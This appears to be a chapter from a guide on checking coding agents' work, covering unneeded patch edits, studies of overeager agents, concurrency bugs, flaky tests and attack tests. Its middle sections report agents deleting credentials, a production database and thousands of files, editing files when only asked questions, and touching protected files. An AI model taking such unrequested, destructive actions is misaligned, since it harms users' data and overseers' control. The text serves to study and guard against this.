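Frame conditions limit what `transfer` may change each time it runs. Whoever assigns a repair to an agent also wants to limit what the agent changes while it works. An agent asked to make `transfer` reject negative amounts might also rewrite the deposit function, an unrequested edit that appears in the patch. It might also take unrequested actions that often leave no trace in the patch, such as deleting an old backup, installing a package, pushing code to a shared repository or changing a server setting.

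An agent's patch can pass every test even if the agent made edits or took actions that nobody asked for. The tests don't detect any edit that leaves their results unchanged, and they don't detect most actions. SWE-bench, for example, grades a patch on a fresh copy of the old code, so if the agent deleted a file elsewhere on its machine, the grade stays the same.

Pass-to-pass tests catch unrequested edits that break behaviour an existing test checks. If the agent's new deposit function drops the cents and an old test deposits 20.40, that test fails. How many such edits the tests catch depends on the suite. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) put 1,962 small artificial bugs into code that agents had changed. The old tests from the test files the agents had edited caught 45.6 percent of the bugs. Old tests probably catch a larger share of bugs in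 old behaviour, since some of the 1,962 were in new behaviour that no old test could have covered.

### Reverting a patch block by block

To find the edits that a task did not need, Goel and colleagues undo them one at a time:

1. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and runs with at most one unchanged line between them count as one block. A new or deleted file is also one block.
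2. Restore one block to its old text and leave the rest of the patch in place.
3. Rerun the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If any test fails, the block is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded.
4. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.

The patch's necessity score is

*N* = (number of needed blocks) / (number of blocks).

Suppose a bank's `transfer` function is `transfer_negative` from the earlier example, and an issue asks for it to reject negative amounts. The tests are the three original ones and a new one that expects an error when A tries to move −30 to B. An agent submits a patch that produces this code, where the comments mark its four blocks:

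```python
def transfer(src, dst, amount):
    if amount < 0:                          # block 1: new check
        raise ValueError("invalid amount")
    if amount > balance[src]:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    if dst not in balance:                  # block 2: new check
        raise KeyError(dst)
    balance[src] -= amount
    balance[dst] += amount

def deposit(dst, amount):
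    if amount < 0:
        return                              # block 3: used to raise an error
    balance[dst] += amount

def describe(name):
    current = balance[name]                 # block 4: new name for "b"
    return f"{name}: {current}"
```

Without block 1, the request to move −30 succeeds and the new test fails, so the block is needed. All four tests still pass when any one of blocks 2, 3 and 4 is removed. The score is therefore 1/4, or 0.25.

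The three unneeded blocks deserve different treatment. Block 2 stops money from vanishing when someone misspells the recipient's name, and a reviewer would probably keep it. Block 3 hides a mistake, because a caller who deposits −5 no longer gets an error. Block 4 only changes a name. A block is "unneeded" if these particular tests do not require it, so Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper limit on the true excess.

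Undoing one block at a time can also give wrong results. If an agent checks for negative amounts in two places, the tests still pass when either check is undone alone, so both count as unneeded, even though undoing both brings the bug back. Conversely, an unrequested helper function counts as needed while another block calls it, because the call fails when the function is missing.

The method takes one test run per block, so it needs few runs on SWE-bench Verified, where the agents' patches averaged just over two blocks of code. It needs more on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, where patches averaged 28 blocks of all kinds.

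### What the extra edits are

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 runs of the command-line coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI across 18 models. Every run had passed its task's tests, 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. Most of the difference came from added tests, so the ratio does not by itself show heavy over-editing, the habit of changing more than a task requires. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. The study counts all unneeded blocks as extra edits. It also counts edits to tests, though its method cannot judge them because the benchmark replaces the test files before grading. Of the extra edits, 61 percent were to tests, 21 percent to code, 13 percent to documentation and 5 percent to comments or formatting.

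Many of the added tests were useful. They caught 68.1 percent of the artificial bugs, compared with 77.1 percent for the benchmark's own tests, and they caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A long patch is therefore a poor sign of over-editing unless the reviewer counts tests and code separately.

The agents' code averaged a necessity score of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for the developers' patches. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. A patch with a single code block always scores 1, because undoing that block restores the bug. This is part of why the averages are high, as half of the developers' patches have only one block. Among patches with several blocks, agents averaged about 0.75 and developers about 0.73.

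On average, 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were not needed to pass the tests. To see whether these blocks did anything, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code and printed the results, then ran the scripts with and without each block. Of the 3,559 blocks they could check, 89 percent changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on an input close to those in the tests. So a reviewer can't skip a block just because the tests pass without it.

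The agents wrote 83 percent of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while building the fix itself, and only 154 blocks while exploring or reproducing the problem. Telling an agent to clean up after debugging would therefore remove few of these blocks. A later section covers training and instructions against over-editing.

The choice of model matters more, and a model's test score is a poor predictor of how much unneeded code it leaves. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified, 80.6 and 81.4 percent, but left 0.34 and 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task. On DeepSWE, where code made up 58 percent of the extra edits, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (solving rate and necessity had a correlation of −0.59). Agents and developers had similar necessity scores there, 0.797 and 0.785.

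### Why the comparison with developers reverses

Developers also write code that no test checks. The tests alone would classify 33 percent of the developers' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified as unneeded, though many of these were surely deliberate. Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter standard, under which a block is unneeded only if the patch without it still passes the tests and keeps any behaviour that the block shares with the human fix. To check for shared behaviour, they ran the same short scripts on the human fix. If the human fix behaved like the agent's full patch and unlike the patch without the block, they counted the block as needed.

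In the bank example, suppose the human fix consists of blocks 1 and 2:

| Block | Tests alone | What a script shows | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reject negative amounts | Needed | No script necessary | Needed |
| 2. Check the recipient | Unneeded | After a failed payment to a misspelled account, A still has 100 with the block and in the human fix, but 70 without the block | Needed |
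| 3. Ignore negative deposits | Unneeded | A deposit of −5 raises an error in the human fix and without the block, but not with it | Unneeded |
| 4. Rename a variable | Unneeded | No difference | Unneeded |

The agent's score rises from 1/4 to 2/4. The human fix rises from 1/2 to 2/2, so it gains twice as much.

The same thing happened in the study. Under the stricter standard, the developers' average rose from 0.864 to 0.970, while the agents' rose only from 0.887 to 0.925, so the agents went from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. The standard favours developers because it compares their patches with themselves. Any developer's block that changes behaviour counts as needed, which reclassified 84 percent of the blocks that the tests had left as unneeded. An agent's block counts only if the human fix behaves the same way, which reclassified 35 percent. When the researchers counted every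 change in behaviour as needed for both groups, the agents averaged 0.978 and the developers 0.970.

The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents over-edit more than developers, because each standard favours a different side and the gaps are small. A more useful finding for a reviewer is that 1,586 of the agents' 3,559 checked blocks, or 45 percent, changed behaviour that the human fix left unchanged. Some of these changes may be improvements, but nobody asked the agent to make them.

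### Removing the extra code

Reviewers in practice have no hidden tests to rerun, so Goel and colleagues also tried ways of removing unneeded code without those tests. They judged the results by the stricter standard. Precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed.

One option was to stop the agent as soon as its own tests passed. Of these early patches, 97.3 percent still solved the task, but the necessity score rose only from 0.700 to 0.710 because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code.

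Another was a self-audit, in which the researchers showed the model the issue and its complete patch, and asked it to justify every code block and drop any it could not. Where the original model was unavailable, a related one did the audit. The models dropped 1,238 blocks, of which 813 were unneeded, and left 1,478 unneeded blocks in place.

The last option was pruning, which undoes each block in turn and leaves it out for good if the remaining tests pass. The tests were the agent's own, with or without the project's existing ones.

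| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Removing only blocks that both the audit and the fuller pruning chose | 2,344 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

Pruning finds nearly twice as much unneeded code as the audit, but more than half of what it removes is code the program needs. The 89.1 percent figure also overstates how safe pruning is, because pruning never removes a patch's only code block, and 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had just one. All the failures were among the other 1,027 patches, about a quarter of which broke. Pruning was also impossible for most patches in the study, usually because the agent had left no separate test command to rerun.

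The bank example shows two ways pruning can go wrong. If neither the agent nor the project tests a payment to a misspelled account, pruning deletes block 2, which protects the sender's money. If the agent wrote a test that a deposit of −5 raises no error, pruning keeps block 3, because that test requires the unrequested behaviour.

It is worth asking the agent to audit its own patch in almost any case, since this takes one prompt and rarely breaks the fix, but about two thirds of the unneeded code will remain. Pruning works better when it flags code for review than when it deletes code automatically. For each block the tests pass without, the reviewer can look for a sentence in the task that calls for it. If there is one, the block should stay and the suite needs a test for it. Otherwise, the agent should explain the block or remove it. Automatic pruning makes sense only where the tests are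 thorough and someone reviews what was removed.

### How often agents act beyond the request

An agent can submit a patch with no unneeded blocks and still do damage outside the patch. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an action overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data without the user's explicit or implied permission. For example, a request to fix a bug implies permission to run the tests, but not to empty the user's home folder.

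In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials. They had also removed the junk, so a test of the requested task would have passed.

Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, three of the products (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) acted beyond the request in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, acted beyond the request in 0.2 to 4.5 percent. The software around the model made a large difference, since the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent across products. In one set of scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what the user had agreed to, but it did in 17.1 percent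 of runs after Qu and colleagues removed that statement.

*SNARE* (2026) found a similar rate over 10,000 runs, with unauthorised actions on 19.51 percent of harmless tasks. Both projects designed their scenarios to tempt agents into overstepping, so ordinary work should produce lower rates.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 recordings of real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model continue it by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's tools. In one version, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions from then on and never requested a change. Kimi K3 still created, edited or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

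In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback instead of stopping the run, and whether this would create a duplicate task. The model agreed with both criticisms, edited three files and made another change the user had not mentioned. When asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek replied that it was fully feasible and already done.

These rates come from a model acting as judge and include harmless edits. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the judge on three, in which the agent had changed only comments or documents. Lim and Neo kept the strict rule that any edit counts. If only changes to the program's behaviour counted, the rates might be little more than half as high, though ten sessions are too few to say. Lim and Neo also found that agents often changed protected files when the protection interfered with a task.

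A developer who asks why `transfer` rounds balances may want to know the reason before deciding whether to change it. If a conversation should not have changed any files, checking the list of changed files takes a few seconds.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had run into a credential mismatch and, on its own initiative, tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the application's data.

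Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to request the deletion. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, but its API carried it out immediately. The backups also seemed to be gone.

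Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes Crane, who spread the blame more widely: "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API". The two accounts support him on this, since a narrower token or a delay would have limited the damage whatever the agent decided.

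An agent can also delete the wrong things while doing what the user asked. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database with years of course data while updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent mistook the live system for duplicates that were safe to delete.

In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the originals. When the agent cleared the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026). It also deleted the contents and history stored in the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of the lost files by name but not restore them.

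### Checking what the agent did

The before-and-after comparison from the previous section also works on an agent's whole session. For the repair of `transfer`, the agent might be permitted to change the file that contains the function, its test file and the temporary files that the tests create, while any other change would need an explanation.

Snapshots of files miss actions on other machines and files that the agent only read. Qu and colleagues therefore combined them with a log of the agent's commands. They needed a separate log for the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, because those tools bypass the command line. The table shows where a reviewer could find evidence of five actions:

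| Action | Patch | Tests | Files before and after | Log of commands and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the login page | Yes | Only if a test checks what changed | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes a credentials backup outside the project | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Installs a package without listing it in the project | No | Only on a clean machine | Yes | Yes |
| Reads a file of passwords | No | No | No | Yes |
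| Deletes a database on a remote server | No | Only if a test uses that database | No | Yes |

If a package is on the agent's machine but missing from the patch, the tests can pass on that machine and fail on everyone else's. Running the tests again on a clean machine reveals the problem.

The files need to be compared as well as the log read, because a command can do more than its text suggests. In the September case, the log might have shown only a command to clear a test copy, but a file comparison would have shown that 48,218 originals were missing. The earlier snapshot has to be stored where the agent cannot write, since an agent that can delete the project's history can also delete a snapshot stored beside it.

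These checks find damage only after it has happened. For actions the user could not undo, it is safer to restrict the agent beforehand by giving it a token that works only on a test database, requiring approval for deletions, and keeping a backup that its account cannot reach.

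## Finding failures that depend on timing and thread order

The checks so far rely on a program always doing the same thing when it has the same input and starting state. A program with several threads may not. A thread is a sequence of steps that a program runs alongside others, and all of a program's threads share the same memory. The scheduler, normally part of the operating system, controls when each thread runs, and this timing varies from run to run. If the result depends on the timing, a passing test shows only that one order of steps worked.

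A bank needs threads because many customers pay at once. The three original tests call `transfer` from a single thread, so they cannot show what happens when two payments overlap.

### The lost update

To carry out `balance[src] -= amount`, Python reads the old balance, computes the new one and writes it back. Suppose account A holds 100, and two threads withdraw 30 and 50 from it. The final balance should be 20, but the steps can fall in this order:

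| Thread 1 (withdraws 30) | Thread 2 (withdraws 50) | Balance of A |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 100 | | 100 |
| | Reads 100 | 100 |
| Computes 70 | | 100 |
| | Computes 50 | 100 |
| | Writes 50 | 50 |
| Writes 70 | | 70 |

The customer has received 80, but the balance has fallen by only 30, because thread 1 overwrote thread 2's update.

Each thread's steps stay in order, so choosing which three of the six places go to thread 1 determines the interleaving. That gives 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 interleavings. The final balance is correct only if one thread writes before the other reads. Each thread reads first and writes last, so one withdrawal must finish before the other starts, which happens in only two interleavings. Of the other 18, nine leave 70 in the account and nine leave 50.

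For threads with *m* and *n* steps, the number of interleavings is

(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! × *n*!).

Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756, and a third thread of ten steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

A scheduler usually lets a thread run for thousands of steps before interrupting it, so the first withdrawal tends to finish before the second begins. If the scheduler instead chose each of the 20 orders equally often, 90 percent of runs would go wrong and a test with two threads would soon expose the fault. Suppose the scheduler interrupts a thread every 5 milliseconds, and 0.2 microseconds pass between the read and the write. An interruption then falls between them about once in 25,000 withdrawals. A test with two withdrawals would almost always pass, but a bank with a million withdrawals a day would have about 40 such interruptions daily. Each causes an error only if another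 thread then changes the same account.

The balance check has the same weakness. If account A holds 100 and two payments of 80 both check the balance before either changes it, both go through and the bank pays out 160.

### Kinds of concurrency bug

People use "race" loosely for any fault that depends on timing, but a data race is a narrower kind of fault that tools can look for directly. The safety failures in the table differ from the liveness failures in that they show in a finite part of a run.

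| Bug | Meaning | Example in the bank | Failure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data race | Two threads access the same memory with nothing to force an order, and at least one writes | Two unprotected withdrawals from A | Safety |
| Atomicity violation | Another thread interferes with steps that should act as one | A second payment spends the money between the check and the withdrawal | Safety |
| Order violation | Two steps happen in the wrong order | A payment reads the table before another thread has loaded it | Safety |
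| Deadlock | Threads wait for each other in a circle | Two payments each hold an account that the other needs | Safety |
| Starvation | A thread could continue but never gets its turn | Newer payments keep overtaking an old one | Liveness |

A deadlock also breaks the liveness requirement that every payment eventually gets an answer. It still counts as a safety failure because the run reaches an identifiable state from which the waiting threads can never continue. A tool that records which thread waits for which can detect that state, whereas an ordinary test only hangs. Starvation has no such state, since the old payment might get its turn next, so Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness* treats freedom from starvation as a liveness property.

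The usual protection is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. An agent can add locks and leave the fault in place:

```python
def withdraw_split(name, amount):
    with lock:
        current = balance[name]
    current -= amount
    with lock:
        balance[name] = current
```

The lock covers every access to the table, so there is no data race. But another withdrawal can still run between the two locked parts, and all 20 interleavings remain possible. The correct version holds the lock from the balance check to the final write. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of failure as a general reason to look beyond data races, and includes an example in which a withdrawal and a deposit corrupt a balance.

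Locks can also introduce new bugs. An agent might give each account its own lock so that unrelated payments don't have to wait for each other:

```python
def transfer_deadlock(src, dst, amount):
    with locks[src], locks[dst]:
        check(src, amount)
        balance[src] -= amount
        balance[dst] += amount
```

If A pays B while B pays A, one thread can take A's lock and the other B's, and then each waits forever for the other's lock. A payment from A to itself hangs even with one thread, because a thread that holds an ordinary Python lock cannot take it again. Taking the locks in alphabetical order, and only once when the accounts are the same, avoids both problems. Using one lock for the whole table also avoids them, but then only one payment can run at a time.

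### What each check guarantees and costs

| Check | What a clean result shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | The fault is probably not frequent under these conditions | One normal run each time |
| Race detector | The tool saw no data race in the code that ran | 2 to 20 times the running time and 5 to 10 times the memory, for Go's detector |
| Randomized scheduling | A fault of a given complexity had at least a known chance of appearing | Many runs, each 2 to 3 times slower in the 2010 prototype |
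| Model checking within bounds | No interleaving within the bounds has a fault of the kinds checked | Grows so fast that only small programs are practical |

All four depend on the test's input. If no test ever runs two payments at once, none of them will find the lost update.

**Rerunning.** If a fault appears once in 1,000 runs, 100 reruns will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and even 1,000 reruns will miss it 37 percent of the time. These figures assume independent runs, but repeating a test on an idle machine tends to repeat the same timing.

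Running tests on a heavily loaded machine can still miss these failures. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) ran six programs with known bugs a million times each under heavy load. Three of the bugs never appeared. In one of those programs, a work queue, they tracked 168 possible orderings of pairs of events, and the loaded runs covered no more than 20 percent of them.

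**Race detectors.** A race detector records each thread's memory accesses and checks whether a lock or some other mechanism forced an order on them. It can therefore report the unprotected withdrawals even in a run that ended with the right balance, where comparing results would not reveal the problem. Go includes a race detector, and the table lists its typical overhead. According to Go's manual, *Data Race Detector*, it finds only races that occur while the program runs, so it misses races in code that the tests don't reach. It also would not report `withdraw_split`.

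**Randomized scheduling.** A tool can take over from the scheduler and choose the order of steps itself. Tossing a coin at each step to pick the thread would produce a wrong balance in three quarters of runs of the two withdrawals, but it rarely exposes bugs that appear only if one thread gets far ahead. If thread 1 must take 20 steps before thread 2 takes any, the coin has to land the same way 20 times, which happens about once in a million runs.

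Burckhardt and colleagues' method, PCT, makes far fewer random choices. It depends on a bug's depth, *d*, the smallest number of ordering conditions that is enough to trigger it:

1. Give every thread a random priority, and always run the highest-priority thread that can continue.
2. Choose *d* − 1 steps of the run at random. When a thread reaches one of them, drop its priority below all the others.

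With at most *n* threads and *k* steps, each run finds a given bug of depth *d* with probability at least

1 / (*n* × *k*^(*d*−1)).

The lost update has depth 2, because each thread must read before the other writes. With two threads and six steps, each run is guaranteed at least a 1/12 chance of finding it, so 35 runs give at least a 95 percent chance. The actual chance per run is higher, at 1/3, because the update is lost whenever the drop in priority falls between the first thread's read and its write, which covers two of the six possible places. Eight runs are therefore enough to reach 95 percent.

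In the experiments, heavy load missed three bugs that PCT triggered in 70, 16 and 0.2 percent of runs. PCT can also repeat a failing thread order from the same random seed, which makes the bug much easier to study. But its guaranteed minimum chance of triggering a bug in each run falls quickly in large programs. Firefox ran 12 threads and about 3 million relevant steps, so the minimum for a bug of depth 2 was only one in 36 million. The researchers found their new Firefox bug while searching at depth 1, where the minimum was one in 12.

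A model checker systematically tries the possible thread interleavings. *Finding and reproducing heisenbugs in concurrent programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues) describes CHESS, a tool that does this by taking control of the scheduler. CHESS needed about 200 runs to find a bug in one of the six programs and about 1,000 in another, while PCT found those bugs on its 6th and 35th runs. However, only a systematic search can show that no bad order remains, and only if it finishes.

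A less demanding approach is to check a simplified description of the threads and locks. In *CIR+CVN* (2026), a language model writes such a description from a specification, and a checker searches it for deadlocks and lost signals between threads. As with a proof, the result holds only for the description.

### CONCUR: model checking code from 23 models

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker to judge concurrent programs written by 23 language models. The researchers adapted 43 of the benchmark's 115 Java problems from a standard textbook, and the other 72 are variants that Gemini wrote and people checked. Each prompt requires a complete program that starts several threads but keeps the numbers of threads and repetitions small.

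A program passes if it compiles and Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java, finds no fault. PathFinder looks for deadlocks, data races, starvation and uncaught exceptions, which are errors that stop a thread because no code handles them. The researchers also made it reject programs that start only one thread. For each problem, they measured how many steps deep the search went on a correct solution, then let it go up to ten times as deep on the models' programs, within a time limit.

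The table shows the four strongest models and two weaker ones. The last five columns count errors on the first attempt and omit a few rarer types.

| Model | Passed on first attempt | At least one pass in three | Did not compile | Deadlock | Data race | Uncaught exception | Search broke off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
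| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% | 11 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 61.7% | 41 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | 12.2% | 103 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The weakest models mostly failed to write valid Java. The four strongest rarely had that problem, and at most 8 to 12 of their 115 programs each had a deadlock or a data race, depending on the model. Those are the faults an ordinary test is most likely to miss. The error counts are rough. GPT-5 had 26 failed programs, but its error counts add up to only 22, including one single-threaded program.

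The ranking of the top two models also depends on a scoring rule. Huang and colleagues counted a program as wrong if PathFinder crashed or ran out of resources while checking it, because PathFinder had finished on the correct solutions. If all those programs were right, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would tie at 93 of 115. The "one in three" column assumes that someone can tell which of the three programs is correct, so a developer without a model checker can't count on the full benefit.

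Comparing code with the textbook solution was a poor substitute for checking it. On CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two pieces of code are, Mistral 7B scored 0.50 and GPT-5 only 0.58.

To check how reliable a pass was, two of the researchers examined 115 of the 829 programs that had passed on the first attempt. They confirmed that 106 were correct, a precision of 92 percent. Of the other nine, four passed wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that never interacted, and one left a class incomplete. In one program, each thread created its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share. This prevented data races, but the threads did not share the object as required. PathFinder can catch such mistakes only if the code contains assertions about the right results. The 92 percent also does not measure how often PathFinder rejected correct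 programs.

The bounds also limit what a search can find. A search with two threads and ten repetitions will not find a fault that needs three threads or a thousand repetitions. Huang and colleagues argue that larger numbers would rarely add new kinds of behaviour, and a separate study gives this some support. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examined 201 fixes to intermittently failing tests in Apache Software Foundation projects and found that almost all the failures caused by concurrency needed only two threads. Small bounds are a sensible start, but a pass within them does not prove that a bank with thousands of threads is free of such faults.

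### Agents that find and fix concurrency bugs

Real projects are longer than benchmark problems. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) combines an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a controlled scheduler. The agent sees which variables the threads shared in real runs, reads the relevant code and proposes an order of events that might cause a failure. The scheduler tries to enforce that order and chooses all other steps at random. The agent then revises its proposal based on the result.

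One bug it found in Firefox's JavaScript engine resembles the lost update. The engine keeps a list of WebAssembly code blocks and a flag that is true if the list has any entries. One thread removed the last block, checked the list, which was now empty, and paused before setting the flag to false. Another thread then added a block and set the flag to true. The first thread resumed and set the flag to false, although the list now had an entry. Because the flag was false, the engine later skipped a memory check and crashed. The first thread order the agent proposed did not cause a crash, but a more detailed one did.

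REINS found six new bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers have fixed three of them. Of 1,500 bugs planted in larger programs, REINS found 769, the best conventional tool found 731, and PCT found 413 or 489, depending on its depth setting. REINS's lead over the best conventional tool is small, especially since each tool ran only once. No tool found much more than half of the planted bugs, partly because some bugs need inputs that the researchers did not supply.

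Giving the agent records of real runs mattered more. On five versions of a video encoder with 100 planted bugs, the full system found 68 bugs, but 41 when the agent had to form its theories from the code without those records. An agent asked to read a patch for race conditions is therefore likely to miss bugs that it would find with such records. Random scheduling found 30, all of which the full system also found, so Zhang and colleagues suggest running this cheaper method first. The agent used up to 153 million input tokens on one program, though most were charged at the lower price for repeated text.

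REINS detects only crashes, hangs and failed assertions. A lost withdrawal doesn't crash or hang the program, so a concurrent test of `transfer` needs an assertion that the final balances are right.

At Uber, developers run their tests with Go's race detector every day and find 5 to 15 new data races. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives a language model the race report and similar past fixes. Over 18 months, the tool produced patches for 224 of 404 data races, and reviewers accepted 193. Those fixes took three days on average, compared with 11 days for the others, though the tool may have fixed the easier ones. The models it used date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

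Behrang and colleagues found that a model without such guidance often puts a lock around everything, which can slow the program or hide a mistake. In one common case, two threads accidentally store their errors in the same variable. The right fix is to change `=` to `:=`, which gives one thread its own variable and removes the need for a lock.

### Clocks, iteration order and slow networks

Threads are not the only source of varying results. Each of these faults can pass a test suite for months:

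- **Clocks.** A test makes two payments and expects a daily limit to stop the second. It fails if midnight falls between them. A test with a fake clock can try both sides of midnight on purpose.
- **Iteration order.** A function pays a set of bills until the money runs out. Python can go through a set of names in a different order in each run, so a different bill stays unpaid. Running the test with several orders exposes this.
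- **Network delay.** A payment succeeds, but the confirmation arrives after the caller has given up and sent the request again, so the customer pays twice. A stand-in for the network can make the payment and delay the reply.

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. Luo and colleagues identified the cause of flakiness in 161 of the 201 fixes they studied. In 74 cases the test did not wait properly for something to finish, in 32 threads interfered with each other, and in 19 the result depended on which tests had run before. Networks accounted for ten, clocks for five and random values for four.

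Agents may write more flaky tests than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that the average rate of tests with warning signs of flakiness was 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for people. The difference came mainly from random values and file access, while people were slightly more likely to write risky waits. These figures come from scanning the test code, so they count tests that may be flaky, not confirmed failures.

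### Why retrying a flaky test does not fix it

The quickest way to deal with a flaky test is to run it again and accept a pass. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) report that the Chromium browser project reruns a failed test up to five times, and a single pass is enough to let the change through.

If a test fails with probability *q* in each run and the system allows *r* reruns, the change is blocked only when every run fails, which has probability

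*q*^(*r*+1).

Retrying failed tests hides faults that depend on timing, because a change is blocked only if every run fails. With five reruns, a real bug that makes the test fail half the time blocks only one change in 64, and one that makes it fail one time in ten blocks one in a million.

Many flaky tests point to faults that depend on timing or thread order. In Luo and colleagues' sample, 24 percent of the fixes changed the program, sometimes along with the test, and 94 percent of those fixes corrected a real bug. *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019) reports that developers had to examine the program itself for 34 percent of the flaky tests caused by concurrency.

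Haben and colleagues studied nine months of Chromium's test results and found that tests with a history of flakiness revealed more than a third of the faults. Tools that predict which tests are flaky would have wrongly classified about 76 percent of all faults as flaky. These figures probably understate the danger, because the study counted a failure as a fault only if every rerun failed, so real but intermittent bugs were counted as flaky.

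Adding or lengthening a delay also treats the symptom rather than the cause. *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023) reports that developers had done this in 31 of 49 cases. A longer delay makes the failure rarer, but the test will still fail on a slow enough machine. One test in Luo and colleagues' study paused for two seconds and then assumed that a server had responded. Its developers replaced the pause with a call that waits up to three minutes for the response.

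An agent that edits until the tests pass is especially likely to be misled. If a test fails in one run out of ten, an edit that doesn't affect the cause has a 90 percent chance of passing the next run, and the agent may then stop. The chance that such an edit passes every run drops below 5 percent only after 29 runs. When an agent says it has repaired a flaky test, a reviewer should ask which order of events caused the failure. The reviewer should also ask for a test that forces that order and that fails on the old code but passes on the new. A patch that only adds a retry, a longer pause or an instruction to skip the test does not identify the cause.

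## Checking security requirements

Like other universal requirements, a security requirement forbids something on every input, but it must also hold against an opponent who is looking for an exception. A timing fault that occurs once in 25,000 withdrawals may cost a bank little if it occurs at random, but someone who knows about it can profit by sending overlapping withdrawals all day until one triggers it.

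Testing on typical inputs is misleading for security because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose a program unpacks uploaded archives into a folder and has handled a million ordinary archives correctly, so its measured failure rate is zero. If one odd file name makes it write outside the folder, an attacker who knows that name can make it fail every time.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, describe a real case. The Java library plexus-utils unpacked each file to the folder's path joined with the name stored in the archive. Because `..` means the parent folder, a file named `../escape.txt` landed one level too high. In 2016 the developers added a check that the final path begins with the folder's path. The check compares characters, so it also accepts a neighbouring folder whose name begins the same way:

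| Name in the archive | Where the file lands | Begins with `/tmp/x/target` | Begins with `/tmp/x/target/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/report.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | No | No |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | Yes | No |

More than nine years passed before the developers added the final slash, and a test that replayed the reported attack would have passed the whole time.

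### From a threat to an attack test

An attack test gives a program hostile input and checks whether harm follows. A reviewer can arrive at such tests in four steps:

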